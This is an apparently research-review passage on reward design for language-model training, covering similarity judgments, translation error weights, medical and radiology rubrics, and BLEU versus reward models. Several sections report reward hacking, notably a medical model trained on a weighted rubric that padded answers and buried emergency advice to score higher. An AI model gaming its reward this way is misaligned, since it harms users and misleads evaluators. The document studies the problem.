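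Other studies suggest that agreement depends heavily on the task. In one study of pictured objects, researchers collected 25 odd-one-out answers for each of 1,000 sets of three. The best possible accuracy at predicting those answers was about 67%, according to *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared with 33% for guessing. A claim that models are misaligned requires comparing their agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, which is better evidence of a gap than a model's score alone. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison using patterns of similarity among sentences. For sarcasm and recent slang, the models' correlations with people reached 0.55 to 0.75, but people's correlations with one another were consistently higher.

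None of these items were wrong answers to a question. People who disagree about which of two random word pairs is more similar might still agree that a misspelled name is closer to the right answer than a different name is, as the raters of reading-comprehension answers in MOCHA largely did.

### Similarity as a guide to other people's values

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested a more indirect use of similarity. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", and asked 200 people to rate how similar pairs of actions were, from 0 to 100. Each of the 1,225 pairs received more than 20 ratings. Another 200 people rated the actions for ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness.

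Only the second set of ratings supplied the reward. The similarity ratings served as a standard for the learner's kernel, a matrix that determines how much feedback on one action changes the learner's predictions for others. In the simplest case, 0 is a neutral score and the learner has had feedback on only one action. It then predicts the score of a new action by multiplying the known score by the similarity between the two actions. If stealing a quarter scores −40 and has a similarity of 0.7 to refusing to pay a taxi driver, the learner predicts −28 for refusing to pay before it has tried doing so.

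The researchers took kernels from 20 language and embedding models and measured how well each matched the human matrix. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4's was the highest. For each kernel, a simple learner made 1,000 choices among half of the actions and received a score after each one. It then chose among the other half without further feedback.

Learners with more human-like kernels generally did better on the new actions. The correlation between a kernel's human-likeness and the average reward was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. The researchers found no significant benefit for difficulty. They suspect this is because what counts as difficult varies from person to person.

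A control experiment compared the human matrix with one based only on the length of the descriptions. On new actions, the learner with the human matrix had an average morality score of 71, and about 18 of its choices scored below 50. With the length matrix, the average was 52, and about 438 choices scored below 50. When the reward was description length, the learner did better during learning with the length matrix (80 against 70). Human similarity therefore helped with qualities that people care about, but it was not the better kernel for every purpose.

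The effect was much weaker when nine language models chose the actions themselves, using a written list of past rewards. The correlation with average reward was only 0.1, probably because these models rarely chose badly anyway. The raters were English speakers in the United States, and the researchers averaged their answers, so the experiment doesn't show whose idea of similarity works best for whom.

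*SIRL* (2023), a method for robots, divides the work in the same way. People see three robot movements and pick the two most similar. Training then places similar movements close together in the robot's internal representation. The robot uses this shared representation to learn each user's reward from separate feedback. Two users can therefore agree that two routes across a kitchen are alike but disagree about whether either is acceptable.

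Researchers have also used human similarity judgments to train image models, as *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* describes. Comparable work on language models seems scarce. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) finds that larger models and those trained to follow instructions match people's three-item judgments better, but it doesn't train models on those judgments. Li, Groos and Bent leave using their benchmark in training to future work.

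The nearest case among language models is PrefBERT, which learned partly from MOCHA's human similarity ratings but also from GPT-4's scores. We therefore can't tell from the results of training a policy on it what the human ratings contributed.

### Likeness is not mildness

A similarity judgment can be accurate and still be the wrong basis for a reward. *Seven Strictures on Similarity* describes three glasses, the first containing water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colorless, but someone who is thirsty should treat the third as the near miss for the first. Output A poses the same problem. People could correctly report that it is almost identical to the reference answer, and a reward based on their reports would favor a tenfold overdose.

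Raters might consider harm when judging similarity if they know that a patient will act on the answer, since the pets example suggests that context influences them. But they can consider only the harm they know about, and someone unfamiliar with the drug may see only a difference of one zero. If the developer tells raters to treat dangerous differences as large, the question is no longer about similarity. It would be clearer to ask how bad the mistake is, as developers do when they collect severity ratings.

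Heavier weights in Tversky's formula have a similar drawback. The weight of 10 on tablet strength put the overdose last only because it already reflected a judgment about danger. Adding up separate features also misses how they combine. Output B loses points for "half a tablet" and again for "twice daily", even though the two changes cancel out, leaving the daily dose correct. Someone could add total daily dose as a feature, but would first have to know that it mattered.

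Similarity can still be a reasonable measure when the harm of a mistake grows with its distance from the reference, as it may for the wording of a headline. It could also reduce the number of mistakes that experts have to score, as in the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, if it is used to extend their scores to other answers. Even then, the predicted reward can be wrong when a small difference has large consequences. Suppose an expert gives the correct answer 1 and the 50 mg overdose 0, and a new output recommends a 500 mg tablet. If raters give all three answers a similarity of 0.95 to one another, the kernel method predicts a reward of 0.95 × (1 + 0)/(1 + 0.95), or about 0.49, for a dose a hundred times too high.

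## How do severity weights and rubrics turn expert judgment into reward?

When developers want to measure how bad mistakes are, they usually have experts mark each mistake and label its type. The grader then deducts the severity weight for that type, so a one-character slip can lower the score more than a complete rewording. In most work on such schemes, though, researchers rather than the experts have chosen the weights.

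### Points for translation errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two European Union research projects between 2012 and 2018, is a catalogue of translation errors, such as omissions and wrong terms, that users adapt to their own texts. Annotators highlight the span of text containing each error and record the error's category and severity. MQM's recommended weights are 1 point for a minor error, 10 for a major one and 100 for a critical one, but users may choose others.

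Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set their own weights in what was then the largest study of the method:

| Error | Points deducted |
|---|---|
| Major (may confuse or mislead the reader) | 5 |
| Minor (noticeable but not misleading) | 1 |
| Minor punctuation | 0.1 |
| Non-translation (too garbled to pick out single errors) | 25 |

Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, which is usually a sentence, so 25 is also the worst possible score. Suppose a machine translates a German dosing instruction into English, turns 5 mg into 50 mg, and adds an awkward phrase and a stray comma. An annotator who marks all three errors deducts 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1 points. If a second annotator misses only the comma and deducts 6.0 points, and a third misses only the extra zero and deducts 1.1, the segment's score is the average of the three, 4.4.

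To choose the weight for major errors, the researchers fixed minor errors at 1 and tried values from 1 to 10. For each value, they resampled the data and checked how much the ranking of translation systems changed. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. That is a good reason for organizers to use 5 when ranking systems, but it isn't evidence that readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one, and a patient would likely consider the overdose worse than five awkward phrases.

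The study dropped the critical category because what counts as critical depends on how people will use the text. This was sensible for the study's news articles, but in a medicine's package leaflet that category would separate a dangerous dosage error from an ordinary mistranslation. Punctuation errors get a low weight because software can easily correct them, so the scheme mixes harm to the reader with the effort of correction.

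The purpose of an evaluation can change which errors count as severe. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (Qian, Orăsan and colleagues, 2024) used 5,538 machine-translated posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Two professional translators had marked errors in the posts by how much they changed the emotion. The penalty was 1 point for a slight shift, 5 for a change to another emotion, and 10 for a change to a very different or opposite one. Under these rules, a mistranslated swear word can carry a larger penalty than a wrong fact.

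Qian and colleagues describe 1, 5 and 10 as the weights that MQM suggests, although Freitag and colleagues cite 1, 10 and 100. Qian and colleagues tested the stability of their chosen weights by drawing two random samples in each of 1,000 rounds and correlating the rankings of the scores. The average correlation was 0.27 for the chosen weights and about 0.05 for three alternatives. Even 0.27 is low, but they also chose these weights because they produced scores from −100 to 0, a convenient range for existing prompts.

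### Professional translators and crowd workers

The 2021 study also tested whether it matters who does the rating. It used news translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine-translation campaign. There were ten sets of translations from English into German and ten from Chinese into English, some of them by human translators. The raters were as follows:

| Evaluation | English to German | Chinese to English | Ratings per segment |
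|---|---|---|---|
| Original WMT scores, 0–100 | 100 researchers and translators | 115 crowd workers | 0.47 and 0.86 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | 276 | 70 | 1 |
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Professionals, MQM | 6 | 6 | 3 |

One human translation into English ranked 9th in the original evaluation, behind every machine system, and 2nd under MQM. The two evaluations agreed on the order of only 18 of the 36 pairs of Chinese–English translations that both ranked. Freitag and colleagues report a low correlation between the original scores and MQM for English–German and a negative one for Chinese–English.

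Rater expertise seems to have affected the rankings more than MQM's weights did. The original raters of Chinese–English compared each output with a human reference translation, while the professionals compared it with the Chinese source. A fairer comparison is between the crowd workers and the professionals who used the same 0–6 scale. The human translation that WMT had put 9th came 7th with the crowd workers and 2nd with the professionals, as it did under MQM. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the professionals supplied three ratings per segment instead of one.

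The German results suggest that the crowd workers undervalued paraphrase. In one human translation, linguists had deliberately changed the wording as much as they could. It came 10th in the original evaluation, 5th with the crowd workers and 3rd with both groups of professionals. Crowd workers seem to prefer literal translations because they are easier to check, and so to treat unfamiliar wording as a kind of mistake.

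Professionals were less consistent when scoring individual segments than when ranking systems, and segment scores matter more for a reward. Their 0–6 ratings and MQM scores ranked the systems almost identically, but the correlation between the two for individual segments was only about 0.5. The strictest MQM annotator for Chinese–English deducted an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50, although all had similar workloads.

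The rankings are now out of date because they describe systems from 2020. In 2024 and 2025, WMT relied mainly on Error Span Annotation, in which annotators still mark major and minor errors but then give the translation an overall score from 0 to 100 themselves. No formula sets the weight of an error, so each annotator decides how much the marked errors matter. MQM labels remain useful as training data for learned metrics such as xCOMET.

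### From error labels to token rewards

In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) turned xCOMET's predictions into a training reward. xCOMET labels each span of a translation as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. A severity map converts each label into a number, which every token in the span receives as its reward. This reward shows the policy which words were wrong, whereas an ordinary reward is one number for the whole sentence.

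The researchers compared five maps by training NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, from English into French. They had already fine-tuned the model on reference translations. The last two columns give the trained models' scores on two learned metrics:

| Severity map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | – | – | – | 86.0 | 91.1 |
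| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.9 | 90.9 |
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 86.0 | 91.0 |
| Reversed MQM | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.2 | 84.6 |
| Custom | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.2 | 92.2 |
| Reversed custom | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.9 | 91.3 |

The standard MQM map did no better than fine-tuning alone. All the maps except the binary one put the four labels in the same order, so the differences come from the spacing and from whether the rewards are positive or negative. Ramos and colleagues attribute the custom map's success to its gradual steps, since abrupt changes in reward can make training unstable.

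The custom map is an odd choice for anyone worried about dangerous errors, however. Its largest gap, 4 points, is between a correct word and a minor error, and its smallest, 1 point, is between a major and a critical error. The MQM map has its largest gap, 20 points, between major and critical errors. Suppose that "50" in "take one 50 mg tablet once daily" is a critical error and that each word is one token. The custom map gives the sentence 6 × 8 + 1 = 49 of 56 possible points, or 88%, about the same as word overlap would. The policy does get more precise feedback than the total suggests, because the low reward falls on the word "50".

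Under the custom map, extra words add to the total reward even if they are wrong. Ramos and colleagues say the training algorithm helps reduce this bias toward length by limiting the size of each update.

The comparison of maps covers one model and one language direction, and most differences are about one point. One of the measures was xCOMET itself, and the policy may simply have learned its preferences. On character overlap with the reference, all five trained models scored about 60, below the fine-tuned model's 67.6.

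The custom map was the only severity map that professional translators evaluated. On 200 German translations, two translators gave the model trained with it average scores of 66.9 and 56.1 out of 100, and gave a model trained with one reward per sentence 66.8 and 57.6. On a second set with longer texts, the model trained with token rewards scored 2.3 points higher. Nobody checked whether training with the custom map left more critical errors than training with the MQM map, a difference that would matter to a patient.

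### Physicians' criteria for medical advice

In HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations, physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation and set the point values directly. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model checks whether a response meets it. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available.

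For example, a list for the tablet question might give 8 points for the correct dose, 4 for "once daily", 3 for advice to ask a pharmacist if in doubt, 3 for explaining what to do about a missed dose and 2 for storage instructions. It might also deduct 10 points for a dangerous dose.

| Response | Score | Score without the 10-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dose and frequency, nothing else | 12/20 = 0.60 | 0.60 |
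| Tenfold overdose, right frequency, all the extra advice | (4 + 3 + 3 + 2 − 10)/20 = 0.10 | 12/20 = 0.60 |

If the physician forgets to include the penalty, the answer with the overdose scores as high as the correct one, because the points for its extra advice make up for the wrong dose.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used similar lists to train models. In one version, a language model wrote the criteria and labeled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers set the weights for these labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. In another version, a language model received the whole list and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The second version did better overall.

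They also compared human criteria with synthetic ones, using the single rating for both. A model trained on the human-written criteria scored 34.8% on HealthBench. Training on criteria written by a language model gave 35.9% when those criteria were derived from reference answers and 32.0% when they were not. Expert authorship thus gave no measurable advantage over criteria derived from reference answers, even though physicians had written the test's own criteria. The single rating didn't use numerical weights, so the experiment doesn't test the physicians' point values.

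Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, likewise improved rubrics without physicians. A language model compared pairs of strong responses and added criteria that distinguished them, which raised a trained model's HealthBench score from 0.30 to 0.35. Their theory suggests that errors in ranking the best responses harm training most. *Health-SCORE* (2026) keeps physicians involved at lower cost by condensing criteria they validated for individual cases into general ones.

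Good criteria can still produce a bad reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a weighted sum of medical criteria and tested the model on two parts of HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on consensus criteria, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
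|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Physicians wrote both the criteria in the weighted sum and the consensus criteria, but training a model on the weighted sum raised its score on the first set and halved its score on the second. The model's answers also became four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was almost 11,000 characters long and failed both consensus criteria for that case. In another reply, the advice to call emergency services came after more than 2,000 characters.

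The cause was visible before training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming another concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore gain reward by dropping the key advice and naming a few more items.

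Grouping the criteria reduces this problem. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the tablet example without the penalty, a group worth 12 points for dose and frequency would cut the overdose answer's score from 0.60 to 0.40 and leave the short correct answer at 0.60. The overdose answer still gets 0.40 because the group scores are added together.

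With the grouped reward, appropriateness was still well below its level before training, partly because the untrained model gave cautious answers that met few of the detailed criteria. A language model scored the answers rather than a clinician. But two judges from different companies also preferred the untrained model's answers to the weighted-sum model's, in 66% and 94% of pairs, without seeing a rubric.

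### Missed findings and false alarms in radiology

Severity can also depend on the patient. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) presents a metric for chest X-ray reports, developed with cardiothoracic radiologists. A language model lists the abnormal findings in the generated report and the reference report and gives each a weight. Urgent findings, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that collapses a lung), get a weight of 1. Findings that change treatment but aren't urgent get 0.5, those with little effect on care get 0.25, and expected or harmless ones get 0. Calcium in the aorta gets 0 in a 75-year-old patient but may get 0.5 in a 25-year-old.

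The score is the credit for correct findings minus the weight of false ones, divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference. (A separate formula keeps negative scores above −1.) If the report gets an important detail of a finding wrong, the credit falls from w to w²/(w + 0.5). Suppose the reference contains a tension pneumothorax and a nodule, with a total weight of 1.5:

| Generated report | Score |
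|---|---|
| Misses the pneumothorax | 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 |
| Misses the nodule | 1/1.5 = 0.67 |
| Reports both, but puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side | (0.67 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.78 |

The report that puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side counts as the nearest miss. This makes sense if a radiologist checks the report against the image, as Baharoon and colleagues assume, because the mention of a pneumothorax draws the radiologist's attention to it. A doctor who treated the patient based on the report alone might rank that mistake as the worst.

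The weights brought the metric slightly closer to expert judgment. Six radiologists had counted the significant errors in reports on 50 cases. The metric's rank correlation with their counts was 0.72 to 0.74 when it simply counted the errors it found, and 0.77 to 0.80 when it weighted them. *CARE-X* (2026) used the metric as an outside check on a model trained with other rewards. That model scored better than its competitors, but the researchers didn't score it before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this check what the training changed.

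Two other projects put clinical errors into the training reward. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, combined text-similarity metrics with a language model's count of clinical errors. Errors per report fell steadily during training when the reward included this count, but fluctuated without consistent improvement when it didn't. In the final model, 14.8% of reports had four or more errors, compared with 32.3% for an earlier model, MedVersa. Four radiologists also rated the final model's reports highest, though agreement among them was only 0.54.

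*RadHiera* (Du, Yang and Li, 2025) goes further and weights errors by severity. For each medical condition, the reward adds a weight if the report's conclusion correctly names the condition and subtracts the same weight if the conclusion misses or invents it. Critical conditions have larger weights, though the paper doesn't list the values. Adding this term raised a measure of diagnostic accuracy from 0.368 to 0.394. The experiment didn't test equal weights, so the gain may come from rewarding correct diagnoses at all rather than from weighting them by severity. The formula also penalizes a missed pneumothorax and a false alarm equally, though few patients would consider them equally bad.

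### Ranking the qualities of a tutor

A good reply to a student's mistake has several qualities that can conflict. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) uses tutor replies that annotators had already rated on eight qualities. Earlier work added up the ratings with equal weights, which produced many ties. Petukhova and Kochmar started with weights based on their own reading of the dialogues: 1 each for locating the mistake, giving guidance and being coherent; 0.5 each for identifying the mistake and making the next step clear; 0.25 each for not revealing the answer and sounding human; and 0.05 for an encouraging tone.

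Four annotators then compared pairs of replies. When a pair's weighted scores differed by more than 0.5, the annotators agreed with the ranking in 88% of the cases they all judged. One disagreement concerned a student who had given 99 as the value of 6 times 9 + 2. A reply that explained the order of operations scored 4.55, the maximum. Another scored 3.30 and asked only for the student's first step, but the annotators preferred it because it led the student to find the mistake.

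After discussion, the annotators agreed on an order of priorities:

1. Factual accuracy, without contradictions or nonsense
2. Identifying and locating the mistake
3. Guiding the student step by step
4. Addressing the core misunderstanding
5. Not giving away the final answer
6. Clarity and coherence

Coherence had one of the highest weights at the start but came last in this order. The order doesn't decide every case, since the annotators preferred the question about the first step even though it only partly identified the mistake.

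Petukhova and Kochmar then trained preference reward models. A small one trained on the weighted scores matched the human choices 68% of the time. Adding training pairs in which a language model had improved a reply in one respect, such as how well it located the mistake, raised this to 74%. Two general reward models about 16 times as large reached 64% and 68%. They haven't yet trained a tutor on the result.

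The four annotators had degrees in computer science or language processing, and the study doesn't describe them as teachers. Petukhova and Kochmar acknowledge that teachers, or students of different ages, might rank the qualities differently. A child close to giving up on math may need encouragement more than a weight of 0.05 suggests.

### Should experts set the weights?

Experts know facts that determine how much harm a mistake does. A radiologist knows which findings need treatment within the hour, and the professional translators recognized a correct paraphrase that the crowd workers penalized. If experts write down their severity weights, other people can dispute those weights, just as they can dispute the written rules of a language-model judge.

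These advantages support using experts to find and label mistakes, but they offer less guidance on who should set each label's weight. Professional translators labeled the errors in the 2021 study, but the researchers chose the weight of 5 to keep rankings stable. Ramos and colleagues chose their map for its effect on automatic scores, and Gunjal and colleagues set their weights by hand. A reward can therefore appear to reflect expert judgment even though no expert endorsed the gaps between its values.

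Researchers can instead estimate the weights from experts' overall judgments. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes RadCliQ, which combines four text metrics in a way meant to match radiologists' judgments. But its score, like PrefBERT's, averages over raters who disagree.

Experts may also overlook harms to other people. A physician can read a long answer quickly and find the one urgent sentence, but a frightened parent may not. In the radiology metric, inventing a harmless finding carries no penalty because its weight is 0. That suits a radiologist who would ignore the finding anyway, but a patient who reads the report might worry about it or have to explain it to an insurer. Translators may treat a clumsy sentence as a minor error, although a business that publishes it could lose customers.

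A severity weight combines a judgment of how likely a mistake is to cause a certain harm with a judgment of how bad that harm is compared with others. A pharmacist is well placed to estimate how likely a 50 mg dose is to make a patient ill. But comparing that illness with an unnecessary trip to the pharmacy takes a value judgment rather than knowledge of drugs, and patients who judge differently would need different weights.

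## When do graders disagree, and how do models trained on them differ?

Graders that work differently may still rank most outputs alike, in which case a developer's choice of grader would hardly matter. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared several graders, including BLEU, on about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers to a prompt and pick the better one. A grader agreed with the user if it scored the chosen answer higher. BLEU needs reference answers, which the website doesn't have, so the researchers collected them from other language models.

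| Grader | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Rule that prefers the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a strong model | just over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Preference reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Preference reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% or 75.6% |

The paper reports 77.6% for the largest reward model in its results but 75.6% in its introduction, and its tables don't show which is correct. With either figure, counting shared word sequences came within four points of a 27-billion-parameter model.

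BLEU's agreement with users depended heavily on the reference. When a very small model wrote the reference, agreement fell to 60.9%, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer. With references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, agreement was still only 69.5%, probably because those references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers.

Two graders can agree with users at similar rates and still often disagree with each other. If one matches users on 74.2% of pairs and the other on 77.6%, they could differ on as few as 3.4% of the pairs or as many as 48.2%. If their errors were independent, they would differ on about 37%. BLEU and the reward models must make some of their errors on different pairs, because combining them matched users more often than using either alone.

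The test has limited bearing on near misses. It excluded pairs that users had called a tie, which probably removed many cases where two answers were about equally flawed. We also can't tell from a user's choice whether either answer was wrong.

### Conditions that predict disagreement

Graders are likely to disagree when correct answers can look very different from one another. In a larger sample of 18,219 pairs, BLEU did well on writing and code but poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues suspect this is because equivalent answers can be expressed in many ways. The answer "0.5" has no word in common with the reference "1/2", so BLEU scores it as a complete miss, while a grader that computes both values marks it correct.

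Graders also disagree about small changes with serious consequences, unless someone has told them what to look for. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took model answers to medical questions and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication. Clinical reviewers checked 117 of these pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. The rubric scores often stayed the same. In one example, the same rubric gave nearly equal scores to a safe instruction and a hundredfold overdose.

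The rubrics worked best when a criterion named the fact to check, and worst on errors that nobody could have anticipated when writing the criteria. In a separate test with pairs of correct and false answers, the published figures imply that detailed rubrics scored the correct answer higher in about 77% of the hardest pairs. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked specific facts, that share fell to about 47%, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. A pharmacist can notice an overdose without a criterion for it, so we should expect rubrics and experts to disagree most about unusual errors.

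One grader can catch a mistake that another misses. *Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. The question is how many female students are enrolled. One query reads an unnecessary table but returns the right number. Another has the right structure but searches for "Female" where the database has "F", so it returns the wrong number. A reward that compares only the results gives the first query 1 and the second 0, while a reward that compares the structure of the queries would favor the second. The person who asked wants the right number, but an engineer who maintains the database may be more concerned about the first query, because it is slower and may break when somebody reorganizes the tables.

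The way a grader combines several mistakes matters too. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, reward a model for chest X-ray reports whose sentences lie close to those of a reference report, according to an encoder. One version of the reward averages the distances between each sentence and its nearest match, and another uses only the largest distance. Suppose that report X has four perfect sentences and one at a distance of 0.3, while all five sentences of report Y are at a distance of 0.1:

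| Report | Reward from the average distance | Reward from the largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| X (one bad sentence) | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Y (five slightly inexact sentences) | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both columns use the same encoder and reference, yet the order reverses. A radiologist who fears a single false finding would judge by the largest distance, while an editor who has to polish every sentence might prefer the average.

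People and reward models can also differ in whether they give a broken output any credit. *CogEvol* (2026) presents models that turn a course outline into slides or interactive web pages. The reward for web pages combines a model's ratings of screenshots with an automatic browser test of the page's controls. On 128 pages that people also rated, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25, after both were converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

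That gap may matter little, because in GRPO a grader that is equally generous to every page produces the same updates as a strict one. The order of the pages matters more, and the rank correlation between the reward and the human ratings was 0.75.

The human rater and the reward also disagreed about pages that looked finished but didn't respond when somebody used them. The reward gives such pages 0, as it did for 18 of the 128 pages. The human rater gave 13 of these 18 some credit, though the average for the group was only 0.32 out of 5. The team kept the rule because a policy that earns partial credit for unresponsive pages can learn to produce them. Another reason, from Shang and colleagues, is that outputs with a middling reward can hold up training for a long time. The human score may therefore be a fairer description of an unresponsive page but a worse reward for training.

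### The same model trained on different rewards

Agreement on a fixed set of outputs doesn't tell a developer how a policy will behave after training, because the policy moves toward whatever the grader favors. Li and colleagues tested this directly when they introduced PrefBERT, the small metric trained on ratings. They took two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, a model that already follows instructions, and trained copies of each with four different rewards. They also fine-tuned copies on the reference answers. The table gives average ratings of the resulting answers on a scale from 1 to 5:

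| Training | 3B model, rated by GPT-4 | 1.5B model, rated by GPT-4 | 3B model, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 2.47 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.74 | 3.36 |
| Preference reward model | 3.99 | 3.79 | 2.55 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 2.59 | 2.57 | 1.93 |

GPT-4 rated the models higher after training on either learned metric and lower after training on either measure of text similarity. The drop was much larger for the smaller model. Human raters, however, scored the model trained on the preference reward model far below the untrained one, mainly because its answers were very long. They scored the models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore about the same as the untrained model or slightly higher. With only 150 prompts, differences of 0.02 and 0.10 are too small to show a benefit, but they do cast doubt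 on the harm found in GPT-4's ratings of the 3B model.

PrefBERT's overall average in the human evaluation, 3.36, is lower than its averages on each of the three sets of prompts, which range from 3.5 to 3.6. An overall average can't be lower than all of its parts, so at least one of these numbers is wrong, and PrefBERT's lead may be larger than it seems.

The annotators' remarks suggest which mistakes remained after training with each reward. When prompted to categorize machine learning, natural language processing and robotics, the models trained on text similarity tended to define each term instead. Such an answer can share many words with a reference, so it may score as a near miss on text similarity even though it doesn't do what the user asked. The model trained on PrefBERT more reliably followed limits such as "explain in 2 sentences".

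The ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training, so the policy barely improved even on the measure it was trained to maximize. Li and colleagues suggest the signal was too weak. GRPO may have made this worse by magnifying tiny differences in overlap, including those caused by irrelevant word choices.

### Why did BLEU help elsewhere?

Chang and colleagues got a much better result from an equally simple grader. They trained three models on 5,000 prompts with BLEU or with the 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reward, then averaged the scores on four tests of instruction following:

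| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Preference reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

On the largest Qwen model, BLEU produced almost 90% of the gain that the reward model did. Two of the paper's authors compared answers to 120 prompts without knowing which model had written which. One judged the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%.

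The choice of formula doesn't explain why text similarity helped here and not in the PrefBERT experiment. Chang and colleagues also tried BERTScore as a reward, and with the same five references and 1,000 training prompts, the model averaged 44.2, the same as with BLEU. BERTScore thus raised one model's score by about ten points out of 100 here, but in the PrefBERT experiment it lowered the scores GPT-4 gave to both models.

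The models' starting points are a more likely explanation. The two Qwen models in *BLEUBERI* had not yet learned to follow instructions, and one of them answered a request for headlines with code and some Korean. Such a model can improve by imitating almost any decent reference answer. Li and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions. The official instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 51.2 on the four tests, higher than any model trained with BLEU or the reward model, so such a model may have little left to learn from imitating an ordinary reference answer.

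The quality of the references probably matters as well. Fine-tuning on them gives a rough check, because if copying the references makes a model worse, a reward for resembling them is likely to do so too. In *BLEUBERI*, fine-tuning raised the 7B model's score from 34.3 to 40.0, and to 45.8 with as many updates as in reinforcement learning. In the PrefBERT experiment, it lowered the 3B model's rating by a full point.

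Many of the reference answers in the PrefBERT experiment came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and Li and colleagues note that some of these answers are poor or wrong. The 1.5B model trained on BERTScore lost 1.27 points on the Reddit questions but about 0.4 on each of the other two sets. The poor reference answers may explain the larger loss, although GPT-4 may also undervalue casual answers that the forum's readers would enjoy.

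The choice of prompts also mattered. Chang and colleagues trained on the prompts where the untrained model's BLEU scores were lowest. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, this gave an average score of 45.3. Training on the highest-scoring prompts gave 33.4, slightly below the untrained model. When a model's answers already resemble the reference, the remaining differences in overlap may have little to do with quality. Similarity therefore seems to be a useful reward for correcting large mistakes but a poor one for correcting the small mistakes that remain later.

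The two experiments also differ on length. In *BLEUBERI*, the 7B model trained on the reward model wrote shorter answers than the one trained on BLEU, averaging 554 tokens against 686, so training on a preference reward model doesn't always make answers long-winded. *BLEUBERI* used a different reward model from the PrefBERT experiment and capped answers at 512 tokens during training, half the PrefBERT limit. The model trained on the reward model did use formatting more often, in 91% of its answers compared with 71% for the one trained on BLEU.

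An automatic fact-checker found the BLEU model's answers more accurate on two sets of questions and about equally accurate on a third. This hints at the kinds of mistakes that remain after training on each reward. But the checker scores individual claims regardless of whether they answer the question, so it would miss the failure to categorize described above.

### When a metric inflates its own score

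Comparisons like these depend on an evaluator that doesn't share the reward's preferences. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference when developers improve a system with one metric and then evaluate it with the same or a related metric. They studied translation systems that use a metric to pick the best of 20 candidate translations. This selection doesn't change the model, but it favors whatever traits the metric rewards.

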